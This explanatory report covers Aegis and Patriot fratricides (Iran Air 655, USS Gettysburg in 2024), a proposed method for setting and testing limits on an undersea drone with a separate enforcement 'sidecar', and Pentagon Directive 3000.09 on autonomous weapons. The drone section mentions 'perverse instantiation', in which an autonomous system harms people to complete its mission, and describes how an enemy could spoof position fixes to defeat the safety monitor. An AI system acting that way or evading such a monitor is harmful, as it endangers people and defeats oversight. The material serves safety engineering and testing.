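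The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The tapes showed it climbing steadily, and it had reached 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have seen the climb on his console, but he passed on the report without checking it, and the captain then turned the firing key himself. The adviser said he had "no reason to doubt" his operators.

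Investigators never fully explained the false altitude. Their medical experts suggested that a man under stress, already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had rejected data that did not fit. Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, instead writes in *The Fog of War* that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. If so, part of the blame belongs to whoever designed a system that could reuse a number during an engagement. The large screens that the captain relied on also could not show altitude in real time.

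Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, because a well-written doctrine statement should not have led Aegis to fire at an aircraft that was on a commercial route and sending a civilian code. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly suggests that software able to combine and process the data might have prevented the shootdown.

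A computer would have read the altitude correctly. Whether it would have held fire depends on the statement its crew had programmed, and the conditions the U.S. Department of Defense recorded would have made a good one hard to write. The airliner was flying at 383 knots, within the range of 350 to 400 knots at which Iranian F-14s patrolled. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and followed commercial routes, which covered at least half of the Gulf. Crews had standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A statement broad enough to cover an F-14 in those conditions could easily have covered Flight 655 as well. The airliner's climb was one of the better clues, but Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that even a correct altitude would have been decisive for the captain.

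### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 the group attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

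In the early hours of 22 December, as aircraft were returning to the carrier, the *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an F/A-18. The jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit and survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot accelerated away, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, Air Force Times reports.

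Aegis had several ways to recognise these aircraft, and all were impaired. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes displaying out-of-date replies and sometimes not matching replies to tracks that other units had shared. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had degraded over several weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

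The watch in the control room had just changed, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the team concluded they were more anti-ship missiles. Investigators found that the team should have known otherwise from "multiple data points."

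Part of the explanation is that the ship had rarely worked with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that they had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. The *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strike, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

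Nobody in the control room challenged him effectively. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the contributing causes. Sailors use the phrase for a subordinate's duty to speak up firmly, and repeatedly if necessary, when a superior is making a mistake.

The mistake continued after the first launch. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. Aegis crews can destroy their own missile in flight, as Galluch's team did, but only if someone realises in time that the target is friendly.

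The table separates the human steps from the automated ones.

| Step | Who or what carried it out | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the jets by radar | Machine | The crew had reduced coverage for the helicopter |
| Collecting IFF replies and matching them to tracks | Machine | The equipment and its software were faulty |
| Sharing positions over Link 16 | Machine | The connection kept failing |
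| Telling the new watch about the IFF fault | People | The new operators did not know |
| Judging that the unknown tracks were missiles | People | They overlooked evidence that the jets were friendly |
| Deciding to fire | The captain | Investigators judged the decision wrong on the information available to him |
| Guiding the missiles | Machine | One hit a friendly jet and the other narrowly missed |
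| Ordering a halt | People | No order came for almost five minutes |

Neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times identifies the Aegis setting or doctrine statement in force. Investigators wrote of the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", which suggests a setting that required a person to order the shot. A doctrine statement may still have prepared part of the firing solution. If so, a crew that already expected missiles could have taken the computer's readiness to fire as further evidence of a missile.

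The investigators held the captain responsible but concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction described in the same article and the equipment faults that investigators listed alongside the captain's errors. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Nobody had checked whether the group's equipment and practice, taken together, were still within operating limits.

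The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem had turned out to affect ships "across the board", and that sustained combat by more than 30 warships had exposed other software faults.

### Do Aegis crews control automation better than Patriot crews?

In *Army of None*, Scharre describes the Aegis culture as the opposite of the "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" that Army researchers found among Patriot crews. He points out that Aegis crews understand the rules because they write them, and that an experienced officer has the authority to activate them. Galluch had served for 18 years when he took command of a destroyer, while the Patriot officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Hawley told Scharre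 that daily use at sea also gives Aegis crews accurate feedback on how good they are, which Patriot crews rarely get from their exercises.

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the *Vincennes* shootdown had happened in nearly thirty years. That record ended when the *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly aircraft. It was the only friendly aircraft lost to Aegis in a campaign of more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks, whereas Patriot shot down two while facing far fewer attacks. These raw numbers are only weak evidence in favour of Aegis, because they compare one event with two and ignore how many friendly aircraft were flying near each system.

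As far as the published findings show, an experienced captain, not a computer, made the decision to fire on the *Gettysburg*, just as the Aegis system of control intends. He was wrong because he and his team misunderstood the situation. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is also misplaced trust in automation. Galluch's team guarded the firing key because they distrusted the part of Aegis that launches missiles, but the watch on the *Gettysburg* needed to be just as suspicious of the equipment that labels the tracks.

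Hawley's point about feedback also looks weaker. Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF equipment often failed, so daily use had revealed the problem. The strike group did almost nothing about it, much as the Army had tolerated poor IFF performance in exercises before 2003. Feedback helps only if someone with the authority to repair the equipment or restrict its use acts on it.

Scharre limits his praise of Aegis safety to "at least during peacetime", and both shootdowns happened in combat. In each, the captain acted on a mistaken picture of the situation that the people around him should have corrected. The claim that Aegis crews have tighter control over when a machine may fire is still convincing, but it doesn't show that they are better at recognising a friendly aircraft when they are under attack.

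A strict doctrine statement might have done better than the *Gettysburg* crew, since a jet slowing down to land on a carrier does not normally fly like a cruise missile. But the statement would have needed criteria other than IFF, because a faulty IFF system would have counted against the jet. Crews could check whether a statement relies too heavily on IFF by rehearsing it a second time with IFF replies ignored and counting the friendly tracks that match. The original invented statement would still hold fire on the returning fighter, but the version widened to catch drones would shoot it down.

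## Writing and testing limits for an undersea drone

Engineers and commanders have to settle an undersea drone's limits before it leaves the pier. Once it is deep under water and out of contact, nobody can intervene the way the captain of an Aegis ship can by turning a key, ordering a ceasefire or destroying a missile in flight. Fasano and Silva (2026) propose a method for setting the drone's limits in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Fasano, a US Navy submarine electronics officer, and Silva, a submarine engineer, wrote the study at the Naval Postgraduate School.

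The method is applied to a representative undersea drone of medium to large size that works alone for long periods. The drone maps the seabed, listens for underwater sound, and places or checks sensors. Satellite signals do not reach it at depth, and acoustic messages carry little data, often fail and are vulnerable to enemy interference. Its AI software therefore has to plan the route, adapt the search and ration energy without help. The drone carries no weapons, so the testing duties in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons do not apply to it.

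Fasano and Silva's study is conceptual. They worked from unclassified reports, policy and earlier theses, and they report no trials of any vehicle or software. They name hazards and kinds of test but give no worked figures, so the drone figures below are invented.

### From a hazard to a negative requirement

Defence contracts mostly contain positive requirements, which state what a system must do, such as map a given area in a day. A negative requirement states what it must never do. Fasano and Silva argue that software based on machine learning needs both, because engineers cannot predict everything it will do to meet a positive requirement. A route planner trained to map as much seabed as possible might take a short cut over a protected cable. The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety precepts for unmanned systems call this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes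 unintended harm in order to complete its mission.

Mission analysis for the representative drone identifies three unacceptable outcomes: entering a restricted area, passing too close to undersea infrastructure, and carrying on with degraded sensors. If the infrastructure is a telecommunications cable, which a drone working just above the seabed could snag, engineers might require the drone to stay at least 200 metres away. Fasano and Silva want every negative requirement to include a reference to the hazard behind it. If someone later proposes cutting the 200 metres to 100, the programme manager can look up which accident the limit is meant to prevent.

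Writing the requirement well is harder than it looks. In its 2025 test guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they write in great detail, they may forbid the arm to touch objects and also order it to grasp one. Or they may forbid contact with the objects on a list, which can never include everything that might enter the workspace. If they instead strike out whatever seems untestable, they leave only a general goal, and the designer cannot work out from it what the arm should do. A cable requirement can go wrong in the same ways:

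| Draft requirement | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The drone shall not approach any object on the seabed | Too broad, because it forbids the drone to check a sensor |
| The drone shall not come within 200 m of cables A, B and C | Too narrow, because it omits a cable laid next year |
| The drone shall navigate safely near infrastructure | Untestable, because it gives no distance |
| The drone's true distance from every cable on the current chart shall be at least 200 m, unless the mission order exempts that cable | Testable, but it does not protect uncharted cables |

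Better wording cannot fix the gap in the last row. The drone could look for uncharted cables with sonar, but its detector would miss some, so the engineers would also need a performance bound for the detector. Otherwise the commander has to accept the risk or keep the drone out of badly charted water. The Department of Defense advises programmes to write down such assumptions, because people leave many of them unstated when they plan for human crews. For example, a human navigator would keep clear of a cable-laying ship without a rule.

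A limit that uses the word "never" sets the tolerated failure rate, δ in the notation used for the survey boat, to zero, and no finite number of trials can demonstrate a zero failure rate. Two such limits can also conflict. Suppose the drone must never surface in a shipping lane and must never stay submerged with less than 10% of its battery left. If its battery falls below 10% under a shipping lane, the drone has to break one of these limits, so the engineers must decide in advance which one takes priority.

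### A separate component to enforce the limit

Fasano and Silva put the mission software and the enforcement software in separate containers, which are packages of code that run apart from each other. The mission software chooses actions, and the enforcement container, which they call a sidecar, blocks any that would violate a negative requirement. This design is a form of run-time assurance, like the F-16's ground-collision system.

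They recommend that a different contractor write the sidecar, or that the navy at least buy it as a separate contract item. A company paid for mission performance has a reason to relax a limit that slows the drone. They ask for organisational independence but do not require separate hardware, so both containers could take the drone's position from the same navigation unit. If that position were wrong, the route planner could steer toward the cable while the sidecar calculated a safe distance. Patriot's safeguards had a similar weakness in 2003, when one failed transponder undermined two of them.

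The sidecar therefore has to allow for navigation error. Between position fixes, the drone estimates where it is from its speed and heading, and the error grows with distance. Suppose the error is at most 0.5% of s, the distance in metres since the last fix. The chart may also misplace the cable by 50 metres, and the drone needs 30 metres to turn away. To keep the true distance above 200 metres, the sidecar must act when the estimated distance falls to

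200 + 50 + 30 + 0.005 × s metres.

| Distance since last fix | Estimated distance at which the sidecar must act |
|---|---|
| 0 km | 280 m |
| 20 km | 380 m |
| 60 km | 580 m |
| 100 km | 780 m |

If the route passes midway between two cables 1 km apart, the drone is 500 metres from each. The sidecar will let it through only if it has travelled less than 44 km since its last fix. A mission planner who doesn't know this limit may choose a route on which the drone turns back at the gap, wasting the voyage.

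The sidecar also needs a fallback. Fasano and Silva suggest it could abort the mission, return the drone to a safe state or refuse the action, but the right choice depends on the hazard. Stopping is a poor choice when a current is carrying the drone towards the cable. Climbing takes the drone away from a cable on the seabed but closer to ships, and surfacing may reveal it to an enemy.

Fasano and Silva want the sidecar to encode rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as well as distances, and they describe it as delegated human judgement. The method is convincing for a cable, whose distance the drone can estimate, but much less so for a rule that depends on whether another vessel is hostile, which the sidecar cannot measure any better than a weapon's monitor could.

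The US Department of Defense's safety precepts limit an autonomous function's running time, area and influence over movement. These limits also suit the route planner. Engineers might let it run for 72 hours without contact, keeping the drone inside a marked area and at no more than 4 knots. The speed limit supports the cable limit because, at a higher speed, 30 metres would be too short for the drone to turn away.

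The precepts distinguish a "command entity", who is always a human with authority over the system, from a "control entity", which may be software. In principle, the commander can withdraw the software's authority at any time, but cannot reach a submerged drone to do it, so that authority expires automatically after 72 hours. The department also expects each programme to add its own precepts as it discovers new hazards.

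### Testing the cable limit

Testers usually try to show that a system reaches a required level of performance. For a negative requirement, they have to show that something does not happen, even when they try to provoke it. Fasano and Silva recommend realistic scenarios, stress tests and fault injection, in which testers deliberately break or corrupt part of the system. A test of the cable limit might go like this:

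1. Testers lay a dummy cable on a range with instruments that track the drone independently.
2. They replace the route planner with a script that steers straight at the cable, so the sidecar has to intervene on every run.
3. They add a navigation error within the 0.5% allowance.
4. They record the closest true distance between the drone and the cable. The drone fails if it comes within 200 metres.
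5. They repeat the runs with the real route planner.

Testers must track the drone independently because its log contains the same error as its navigation. The log could show a closest approach of 280 metres when the true distance was 150. Testers should also try errors larger than 0.5%, or switch off the speed sensor. Testers cannot expect the sidecar to keep its distance in those runs, but the drone should detect the fault and abort, since continuing with degraded sensors was one of the three unacceptable outcomes.

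### What 300 clean trials show

As with the survey boat, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the drone's failure rate p is below about 1%, because at that rate the chance of no failures in 300 trials, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, is about 5%. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

A 1% failure rate per approach is far from "never", because a drone that approaches a cable 20 times on each mission would have an 18% chance of violating the limit at least once.

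The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers launch the drone ten times and make 30 approaches on each dive. All 30 approaches on a dive share the calibration done at launch, so if failures come from bad calibration, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials support only a failure rate below about 26%.

Even 300 independent trials cover few combinations of conditions. Suppose that current, water depth, seabed type, time since the last fix and sensor state all affect the result, and that testers divide each into four values. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so 300 trials can cover at most 29% of them. If testers choose at random, they will repeat some combinations and cover only about 25%. A drone that always fails in one of the 1,024 combinations would have a 75% chance of passing all 300 random trials, and one that always fails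 in ten would have about a 5% chance.

Five conditions is a short list. The Department of Defense considers weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, each with many factors, and estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations. If each condition has four possible values, 15 conditions produce more than a billion combinations and 20 produce more than a trillion.

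### Choosing better trials

Testers can cover more with the same number of trials if they plan them. Combinatorial testing relies on the idea that many failures depend on only two or three conditions, such as a strong current and an old position fix. The example has 160 possible pairs of values. Each trial includes ten, and a suitable plan covers all 160 in 16 trials. A plan of 64 trials covers all 640 combinations of three values, whereas 300 random trials would probably miss about six of them.

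A team that can run 300 trials could complete the 64-trial plan four times and have 44 trials left over. The repeats matter because one trial of a pair of conditions will reveal a failure that always occurs with that pair, but will probably miss one that occurs one time in ten. The plan can also miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions are combined.

The 44 spare trials would be most useful near the edge of the drone's abilities. The Department of Defense recommends boundary testing, in which software searches a simulation for conditions where performance changes quickly, so that testers know where to run real trials. Suppose the simulated drone stays 260 metres from the cable in a current of 0.5 knots but comes within 150 metres at 1.5 knots. The software tries 1 knot, then keeps halving the interval in which the result crosses 200 metres. If there is only one crossing, ten halvings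 locate it to within a thousandth of a knot. Testers can then take the drone to sea in roughly that current. They should not use these trials to estimate a normal failure rate, because they deliberately chose hard conditions.

Simulation also makes a much larger test possible. To support a 1% limit in each of the 1,024 combinations separately, testers would need about 307,000 clean trials. If each simulated trial takes one minute, 200 processors could run them in about 26 hours.

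But the department regards simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement. It wants testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator where practical, and to compare the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages, because one wrong assumption can affect every simulated run. Suppose the simulator uses a navigation error of 0.5% when the real figure is 1%. At 60 km from its last fix, the real drone could be 600 metres from its estimated position. The sidecar would not act until the drone's estimated distance from the cable fell to 580 metres, by which time the drone might already be over it. All 307,000 simulated trials would still pass, but a few long dives that measured the error would expose the mistake.

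### When an enemy chooses the conditions

Random trials predict performance in service only if the missions have a similar mix of conditions, as with the classifier for cats and dogs. An enemy, unlike the weather, will choose conditions to make the drone fail. If the drone always fails in one combination out of 1,024 and never in the others, its average failure rate is about 0.1%. An enemy who discovers that combination and can recreate it will make the drone fail every time. More random trials would estimate the 0.1% more precisely, but that average doesn't predict how often the drone will fail when an enemy chooses the conditions.

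Suppose the drone can update its position from an acoustic beacon, and an enemy broadcasts a false copy of the signal. The drone accepts a wrong position, and the sidecar registers a new fix and resets s to zero. The buffer then shrinks to 280 metres when the navigation error may be at its largest. A safer design would keep the larger buffer until a second source confirmed the fix.

The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated opponents look for weaknesses like this one, and red teams that attack the system again after it enters service. It cautions that assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers cannot calculate a failure rate from 50 failed attacks, because these show only that this team, with its particular knowledge, time and equipment, did not find a way in.

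### Limits written by experts and limits learned from data

The formula for the sidecar's buffer is a limit written by experts, which a commander can read, a lawyer can question and a tester can check term by term. Its weakness is the fixed 0.5%, because real navigation error may depend on current, depth and seabed in ways nobody has written down. The data-derived ODD that Christensen and colleagues proposed for cars and aircraft could capture such dependencies.

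But their formula combines the scores from all recorded situations, so many weak matches can add up to a strong one. This is a drawback for a drone whose records come mostly from easy dives. Twelve recorded dives that each score only 0.1 for a new situation give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.7. The new situation would count as inside the ODD even though it doesn't closely resemble any of the twelve. Engineers can correct this by marking situations that should be outside the ODD, but they have to think of those situations first.

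A limit learned from data also needs examples of failure or near failure, and a careful navy will have few records of drones hitting cables. Wiesbrock's probabilistic approach has a related problem. It judges a system by its failure rate over representative cases, but no peacetime sample represents an enemy's choices.

The two kinds of limit work best together when experts set the outer limit from the hazard and recorded data narrow it where the drone performs worse than they expected. If the data suggest that the limit is too strict, someone with authority should approve any change after new tests. Otherwise the authorised conditions would expand whenever the drone recorded more dives without incident.

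### Clearing the drone for one task at a time

No test programme will cover every condition before the drone enters service, but it can cover a smaller set of conditions well. The Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, which clears a system for specific tasks under limited conditions and adds more as the evidence grows. It compares this to the way human operators gain qualifications in stages. For the drone, the stages might be:

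| Task | Main restriction | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Map a training range | A position fix every 10 km and no real cables | The sidecar keeps the drone clear of dummy cables |
| Map friendly coastal waters | A fix every 40 km and up-to-date charts | Long dives confirm the 0.5% navigation error |
| Check sensors near a cable | Only cables named in the mission order | The drone holds its position in the expected currents |
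| Map waters that an enemy may contest | Approval for each mission | Red teams attack its fixes, sensors and messages |

The first task needs far fewer trials than the full set. If testers hold three of the five conditions constant and allow two values for each of the others, only four combinations remain. Testers could then support a 1% limit in each combination with about 1,200 clean trials in total.

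The comparison with human qualifications is limited, however, by how little we know about new systems. An examiner who passes a sailor in calm water knows roughly how people cope in rougher seas. Nobody has comparable experience with newly trained neural networks, so their success at one task is weaker evidence about the next. The Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 shows how easily an organization can treat a good record in one setting as permission to operate in another. Under the department's approach, officials withhold certification for any task without enough evidence, but they will have to resist pressure from commanders who need the drone. The department also concedes that scoring complex decisions is somewhat subjective.

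Testing continues after the drone enters service, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear in earlier tests. The department recommends that operators monitor fielded systems through logs, telemetry and user reports. This is difficult with undersea drones, which send little data during a mission and may not come back after a disastrous failure. If analysts count only the logs they recover, they will underestimate the failure rate.

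### When an update needs new tests

Developers will keep retraining the drone's software, and 300 clean trials of one version do not automatically count for the next. Fasano and Silva would have testers check every new version of the mission software against the full set of negative requirements. The Department of Defense allows lighter testing for changes to noncritical code, provided that developers have isolated it from critical code so a fault cannot spread. These positions are compatible if engineers ask what each change could affect:

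| Change | Could it affect the cable limit? | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New display at the shore station | No, if the code is isolated | A short check of the display and its connection |
| Retrained route planner | Yes, by approaching cables in new ways | All negative requirements in simulation, plus selected sea trials |
| New navigation software | Yes, by changing the position error | Long dives to measure the error, then the cable trials |
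| New rule in the sidecar | Yes, directly | All sidecar tests, including conflicts between rules |
| Same software in a new sea area | Yes, through currents, seabed and charts | Trials in any conditions not already tested |

The retrained route planner is the least obvious case. The sidecar's code has not changed, and run-time assurance is meant to allow such changes to the main controller, but the tests covered the sidecar only with the ways the old planner approached cables. A new planner might approach faster or at a sharper angle. Fewer sea trials are necessary if the sidecar itself enforces the speed limit and the allowance for turning covers every angle. This reduces the cost of testing, since 300 trials take two months at five a day.

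An update may also change what commanders and crews need to know. Fasano and Silva argue that commanders can trust the drone without understanding its algorithms if they have a verified list of what it will not do. The list must include the conditions attached to each limit, and someone has to keep them current. If new navigation software raises the error from 0.5% to 0.8%, the distance the drone can travel after a fix before entering the gap between the two cables falls from 44 km to 27.5 km. If engineers update the sidecar but nobody updates the procedure, the crew will plan a route that the drone refuses to finish. If nobody updates the sidecar either, the drone may go through the gap and pass within 200 metres of a cable.

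## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

If the US Navy armed the undersea drone, the programme would have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, and the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive bans no type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023) likewise reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the policy had not changed.

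The directive in effect requires every programme to have something close to an operating envelope, but it specifies almost none of the values that would define one.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator's ability to stop the weapon doesn't change its class, so an Aegis ship set to Auto-Special counts as autonomous even while the captain stands ready to turn the key that stops it from firing.

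An operator can select either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to be such a group, so if an operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the weapon is selecting the targets.

The department treats missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. Suppose a missile needs six minutes to reach a warship moving at 30 knots. The ship could by then be 5.6 km from where it was at launch, so a procedure might forbid the shot if any other vessel is within 15 km. Without that procedure, the same missile might pick out a merchant ship by itself, so the classification depends on crew discipline as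 well as hardware.

The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The 2023 version drops "human", but the directive's 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem.

The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets to a planner therefore probably falls outside it, even if the planner relies heavily on the recommendations.

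### The limits on an engagement

Testing, training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) must together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The tested conditions (T in the survey boat notation) must therefore include an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon and learns from earlier attempts. Testers need not prepare for countermeasures that no enemy could field, because the requirement covers only "practicable" ones.

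The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The commander sets these limits for each mission, and the programme must build a weapon that can measure them and stay within them.

Third, the weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Under the department's broad definition, jamming, decoys, operator error and unanticipated situations can all cause a failure, so a programme cannot dismiss a wrong attack as the enemy's doing. But "minimise" means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not set a value for δ, the tolerated failure rate.

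Under Directive 3000.09, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but the directive lists this among research priorities and gives no figures. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI parts of a weapon. For the AI parts, the corresponding clause covers requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice, and the testing section calls for AI that is robust "according to design requirements", which come from the programme. The standard is therefore least definite for the classifier, whose errors are the hardest to predict.

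### Testing, training and who is responsible

| Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Set standards for developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still building the weapon | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Set standards for operational tests in realistic conditions, and for data collection after fielding | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Issue guidance on testing AI capabilities | Chief Digital and AI Officer |
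| Run the tests, retest after changes, write the weapon's TTPs and certify its operators | The military department or agency that owns the weapon |
| Set training policy for the whole department | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness |
| Write joint doctrine | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Use the weapon only as its design, testing, training and approval allow | Combatant commanders, who run operations in each region or field |

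Commanders can carry out the last duty only if someone has told them which conditions the tests covered. The service that owns the weapon must therefore regularly review its training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Nobody had warned the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado about such limitations.

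The interface must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot battery that fired when its director meant only to ready the launchers would probably not have met these requirements.

The rules on retesting refer to a system's operating state, which is a record of what the system is doing, and its state transition matrix, which describes how it can move from one state to another. Suppose an armed drone has four states: transit, search, attack and abort. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible moves between them. If an update adds a fifth state, in which the drone waits for an operator's answer, there are 5 × 4 = 20. Testers may have to examine the eight new moves, including one from waiting straight to attack.

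After the first operational tests, the service must check every software change to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of a new state, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again. The service must also monitor changes in the environment, because these can take a weapon outside its tested conditions even when its code stays the same. The testers decide how many trials to run and how to choose them, and the same arithmetic applies as for the undersea drone.

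### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from the top of the Pentagon as well. A flow chart in the directive sorts them roughly like this:

1. If the weapon is only semi-autonomous, or an earlier approval already covers it, it needs no senior review.
2. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it, it targets materiel (equipment rather than people), and it defends an occupied base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks.
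3. A supervised weapon that targets materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels is also exempt.
4. So is a weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.
5. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development, and again before fielding.

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. All three officials in each review must approve.

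At the first review, they mostly examine designs and plans. They verify that the design can stay within the commander's limits, that the weapon and its planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that a realistic test plan exists. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training and doctrine must also be available and in use. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review for the first stage and a full one for the second.

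An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". The services submit the weapons that need approval, and a working group of officials from across the department advises on doubtful cases when a service asks. The department also wants programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, which leaves a record. But the service still decides first whether a change is large enough to need a review, even when it wants to avoid the delay.

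Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the second exemption when their crews use the automatic modes against missiles. The short warning time is a good reason for the exemption, but it applies based on a weapon's purpose, regardless of its record. One of the two Patriot fratricides in 2003 involved batteries in automatic mode, and a restriction to materiel targets does not protect a pilot whose aircraft the software misidentifies as a missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and interfaces.

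In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the testing section, so a waived weapon still formally needs realistic tests. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces this one. It does not let Congress block a waiver, and forces could use the weapon for weeks before the notice arrives.

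### An invented loitering munition

Suppose the Army develops a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Before launch, the commander marks a 4 km by 5 km rectangle and sets a 30-minute limit. The munition looks for one model of radar vehicle and attacks without an operator's approval. An operator can call off an attack by radio, but the enemy can jam the link.

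The munition chooses among all vehicles of one model, so it is autonomous. It attacks rather than defends, so no exemption applies and it needs both reviews. It would still need them if it had a second mode in which the operator picks each vehicle on a video screen, but not if the autonomous mode were removed.

The engagement has to finish within the 30-minute time limit, so if an attack takes 40 seconds from decision to impact, the munition must begin it no later than 29 minutes and 20 seconds after the clock starts.

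The area limit is harder to keep because the target can drive out of it. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a vehicle covers 600 metres in 40 seconds. A munition that cannot break off should therefore attack only vehicles at least 600 metres inside the boundary, which leaves 2.8 × 3.8 = 10.6 of the 20 square kilometres, or 53%. If it can break off until five seconds before impact, the margin shrinks to 75 metres and it can use 93% of the area. The directive requires the munition to stop or seek operator input when it cannot keep to the limits, but it doesn't set how late in the dive the munition must still be able to stop, so that engineering choice determines how much of the marked area the commander can use.

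If a vehicle crosses the boundary while the enemy is jamming the link, the munition cannot reach an operator and has to end the engagement. The programme must then decide what the munition should do with its live warhead. It could fly to an empty field, disarm itself or dive into the ground, and the best choice depends on who is underneath.

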